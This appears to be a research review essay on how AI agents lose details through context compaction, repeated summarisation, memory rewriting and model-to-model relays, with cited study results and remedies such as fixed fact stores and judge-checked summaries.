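Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor also build each summary on the last one, although some agents first try cheaper steps such as trimming long program output. Many store the full history but do not work from it, because summarising it afresh for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

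Suppose a detail survives each compaction with probability 0.9. If each survival is independent of the others, the detail survives ten compactions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Under this assumption, a detail that has survived nine compactions is no more likely to survive the tenth than a new one is. Real details probably differ in how well they last. If half of them always survived and the other half survived each compaction with probability 0.8, the first compaction would still keep 90% of the details, but about 55% would remain after ten, instead of 35%.

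### What any summary must lose

*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that summarizing a history makes some loss unavoidable. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can have the same summary. For example, the user may have asked for seven retries after a failed connection in one history and three in the other. If the summary leaves out the number, even a better model cannot recover it from the summary alone.

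Tirmazi and colleagues show how to calculate the length of the shortest summary that still lets an agent answer later questions correctly. They treat compaction as a message from Alice, who knows the history but not the question, to Bob, who knows the question but not the history. Computer scientists have worked out the shortest such message for many kinds of question. Suppose an agent has checked which of 1,000 software packages a project uses, and each package is as likely to be used as not. The answer about any one package is a single bit, but the summary has to be written before the question arrives, so it needs about 1,000 bits to answer every possible question correctly.

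Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower limit on errors that applies to any kind of compact memory:

P(error) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

H is the uncertainty about the answer in bits once the question is known, B is the size of the memory in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers and a 40-bit memory, at least 59% of answers must be wrong. Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate how much extra memory is needed when the question isn't known in advance. Their estimate is the number of bits needed to specify the question, which can be far too low. In the package example it is about 10 bits, which would suggest that an 11-bit summary was enough.

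If the same events follow two different histories, repeated compaction can make the histories harder to tell apart but never easier, because the divergence between two distributions cannot grow when the same operator acts on both. The histories become distinguishable again only if something outside the summary differs, such as a file that still contains the number of retries.

Real summaries can lose much more than the theory requires. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and used Anthropic's own compaction service to shorten it. They told the model that it would later have to say whether given addresses had been on the list. Its summaries were only about 1,800 characters long, although the instructions didn't specify a length. Using these summaries, the model got 51% to 56% of the answers wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of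 the same size, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time. With the whole list still in its context, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

### Losses after one compaction and after many

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress a list of 2,000 invented drug facts about 37-fold, to roughly 3,000 characters. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 40% correctly and replied that it no longer had the rest, without making anything up. The 40% probably overstates how much of the list survived, because keeping 800 facts in that space would leave fewer than four characters for each. In a separate test by Zahn and Chana, the same model answered 25% of questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold.

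Their test of repeated compaction used 20 unusual project decisions mentioned in passing during a conversation of 88 turns. One was to retry a failed connection seven times instead of the usual three. The model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the result again. On average, 91% of the decisions remained after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. If each round had kept 91%, 75% would have remained after three. The loss was faster, perhaps because each round also increased the total compression, from 9-fold to 17-fold to 31-fold.

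*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) reports a much longer test, in which a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent had to compact its history 108 times while auditing source files. At the start, the agent read ten facts, such as the code for a release freeze, in a file that the test program then deleted. All ten were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries, including the first, so a survival rate of 0.9 per round is clearly wrong for these facts. They had nothing to do with auditing files, so there was little reason to keep them in a summary.

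Agents retain details much better while they are using them. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, found that in one set of tests, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values after every rewrite of their memory. The study also found that compaction helped some models on long tasks, where they would otherwise have lost track of a growing history, but on short tasks, models that tended to stop too early lost 8 points of accuracy.

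The summariser therefore has to guess what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined such failures in coding and web-browsing agents and attributed about 90% of them to omissions. In one case, an agent had narrowed a search to three people and partly confirmed one, Tom, who was the right answer. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. Nothing in the summary looked wrong, so the agent had no reason to suspect an error.

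### Whether memories become generic or only shorter

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "summarization drift" for repeated compression that removes rare details and leaves a clean, generic version of events. Lost details alone don't show this kind of drift, because a memory can become shorter while everything left in it is still specific to the job.

A memory summary can lose details even as it grows. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through the memory of an agent based on a GPT-6 model. In session 8, the fact was 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had 1,255 words and the fact was 93% of the way through. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word limit, so the program cut off the end, and the brand disappeared. By session 50, the summary had grown to 1,943 words. The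 fact was lost because of its position in the text and the way the program enforced the limit.

Other memories do become generic. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that kept lessons from household tasks such as heating, cooling and cleaning objects. At stage 169, the model replaced all 50 lessons in its memory with one ten-step procedure for every kind of task, dropping the conditions under which each lesson applied. The agent still did better with this memory than with none, but most of the benefit was gone. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports a similar sudden collapse when a model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. Assuming a gradual rate of loss per summary would not predict either collapse.

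Claude's summaries of the web addresses were also generic. They described the list as a mix of well-known sites, fake payment pages and Canadian topics, and named only a few typical entries. A reader could guess from them what kind of list it was, but not which addresses were on it.

When a decision is lost from memory, the model can make its usual choice instead. Zahn and Chana's model did so confidently after three compactions. This fits the prior view, but Zahn and Chana tested only decisions that departed from common practice, so losing one could only move the model towards the default. Including some ordinary decisions would show whether the model also replaces those. To find out whether agents share an attractor, researchers could run them on unrelated projects and check whether their memories become more alike.

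### Messages relayed between models

Agents also pass information to one another, often in a model's own words. In the relays run by Ghafouri and Ferrara, each copy of Gemini 3 Flash received only one message and an instruction to share the message's important parts with the next agent. The five studies tracked facts, certainty, differing viewpoints, political arguments and emotion, with 100 runs of 100 messages for each text.

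The news story in the study of facts shrank from 195 words to about 50 and lost roughly two thirds of its tracked details within the first 20 messages, then changed little. If details had disappeared at a constant rate and the same number had remained after 100 messages, about 81% of the original details would have remained after 20, so some details were far more durable than others. The city's name always survived. Hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one message, and quotations, percentages and durations lasted only slightly longer. Readers of a relayed version could say how much the city would spend on its libraries, but only 1% could name the councillor who had opposed the plan.

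In the study of certainty, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners in tones from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 messages, they had all moved to about 4.4, a tone of moderate confidence. This is good evidence of an attractor, because the chains approached the same value from above and below. A small difference remained, with the texts that began as assertive ending at 4.54 on average and the hedged ones at 4.29.

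A relayed discussion of data privacy began with three viewpoints and ended with fewer than one on average. The relays increasingly presented the subject as a framework with principles, and by the end only 59% of them mentioned that every option had drawbacks. When one text contained four arguments about a policy, 25% of the key ideas survived from the two arguments that people usually find more persuasive, compared with 14% from the two weaker ones. Neither political side had a consistent advantage.

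The results for emotion fit a shared end state less well. Five posts about a new job began with emotional intensities between 2.3 and 6.8 on a seven-point scale and ended between 1.1 and 3.7. All five became calmer, but their intensities did not converge, and the second most intense post ended up calmer than one that had started out mild. After 100 relays, only 4% of posts that had expressed disgust still did so, while 96% of anxious posts stayed anxious. When the last instruction asked the model to write for a human reader instead of another agent, only 27% of the anxious posts stayed anxious, and most of the others became hopeful.

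Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model and one relay instruction. The instruction asked for the important parts, which probably encouraged the model to drop qualifications. An instruction to preserve uncertainty and name every source might produce a different end state. Their relays also had no access to the original story or to the world, unlike most working agents.

### What outside feedback corrects

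The best evidence that agents don't degrade as closed loops do is the length of the tasks they now complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time at tasks with checkable answers that take skilled humans up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). If such a task depended on ten details, and each survived a compaction with probability 0.9, all ten would survive one compaction 35% of the time and two compactions 12% of the time. Agents that succeed at tasks long enough to need several compactions must keep the necessary details much more reliably than this, or recover them. METR's figure measures only task success, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

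Saha's coding runs suggest that agents can recover text dropped from a summary by rereading the original files. In 12 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 added a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. The agent compacted its history at least once in every run, and every run passed the acceptance test and 42 further tests. Across the first nine runs, the agents reread material 61 times, and in 24 of these cases they had first read it before a compaction.

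A small calculation shows why access to files matters so much. Suppose each compaction removes a detail with probability 0.1, and the agent comes across a missing detail again before the next compaction with probability r. By the same reasoning as in the two-word example, the share of time for which the agent has the detail settles at

r / (r + 0.1)

If r is 0.9, the agent has the detail 90% of the time, however long it works. If r is 0.1, it has the detail half the time. If r is zero, the detail eventually disappears permanently, as in a closed loop. An agent can therefore be reliable about one part of its state and drift on another.

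Tests are among the more reliable sources of outside feedback for code, because they produce new information each time the code breaks. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the tests then failed. The failure showed that something was wrong, but a test result would not include the user's original instruction.

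For many other instructions, r may be close to zero. A program that retries three times passes the same tests as one that retries seven times, unless a test checks the number of retries. The same applies to a client's ban on a particular database or a rule about where to store data. Selection in program search has the same limit.

Tests rarely check tone and framing. Suppose an agent notes that a fault is "probably" in the code that reads dates, and the next summary drops the word "probably". The agent may then stop looking elsewhere. A failing test can eventually show that the guess was wrong, but dropping the same word from a report on why sales fell might never cause a visible failure.

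People can correct these changes if they notice them. However, when Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people the sweetener texts, they found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative or emphatic. Readers of the relayed news story answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original, though they did recognise that the relayed story was less informative. Human approval could therefore help remove vague or incomplete writing while also rewarding the drift towards moderate confidence.

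Agents can also get stuck checking repeatedly. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs in one set of tests reached 100 or more calls with compaction, at eight times the cost, and none did without it. Some models kept verifying values that were still in their memory. A check that returns the same number adds no information, so feedback helps only when it gives the agent information missing from its current state.

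### Keeping the originals

If a lost detail cannot be recovered from a summary, the obvious remedy is to store it where no later summary can change it. Colaco and Lahjouji compared the two approaches using a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and a long document containing 12 facts. When the model repeatedly summarised its notes, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end. When the program kept the original passages and fetched the relevant one for each question, recall stayed at about 95%, however often compaction took place. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors from summaries would grow faster than the number of compactions. Their results support this only weakly, because the summaries lost roughly half the facts at every frequency tested.

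Zahn and Chana stored each fact separately under an exact key, such as a drug's name and a property. In their main tests, this gave the right answer to every question about a single fact, even after compaction. Unusual wording reduced accuracy to 80%, because the program sometimes looked under the wrong key. Ordinary retrieval, which searches for text with a similar meaning, also worked well until the store contained nearly identical facts with different values. It then found the right fact only 20% of the time.

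An agent also has to know that there is something to look up. A question about the retry limit prompts a search, but an agent that has forgotten the limit may never search for it while writing code. In one of Saha's runs, the store already held four notes relevant to the task, and the agent had tools and instructions for using it, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. Saha therefore had the harness insert stored facts automatically. In the long test of repeated compaction, the harness delivered the ten facts after all 138 compactions, even though the final summary contained none of them.

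The gains have been smaller on realistic coding tasks. Chai and colleagues store the model's internal representation of earlier text and bring back the parts that seem relevant at each step. On long programming tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.8 27B from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. Either missing history caused only a small share of the failures, or the system did not always bring back the right parts.

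Chen and colleagues use the original history to check a summary before the agent relies on it. While one model writes the summary, the agent takes its next few steps using the full history. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps and repairs it if it leaves out something the agent used. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction. It works because most errors affect the agent's behaviour quickly, with 88% of those in coding tasks first doing so within three steps. The check can still miss a detail that matters only much later.

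Storing lessons in a separate memory doesn't protect them if a model keeps rewriting them. The 50 household lessons were already stored this way when the model merged them into one procedure. The reference has to stay fixed, as it does in image editors that compare each new version with the first picture. Even then, a correct note can become outdated when the project changes, so Saha's system attaches a warning to any note about a file that has changed since the agent wrote the note.
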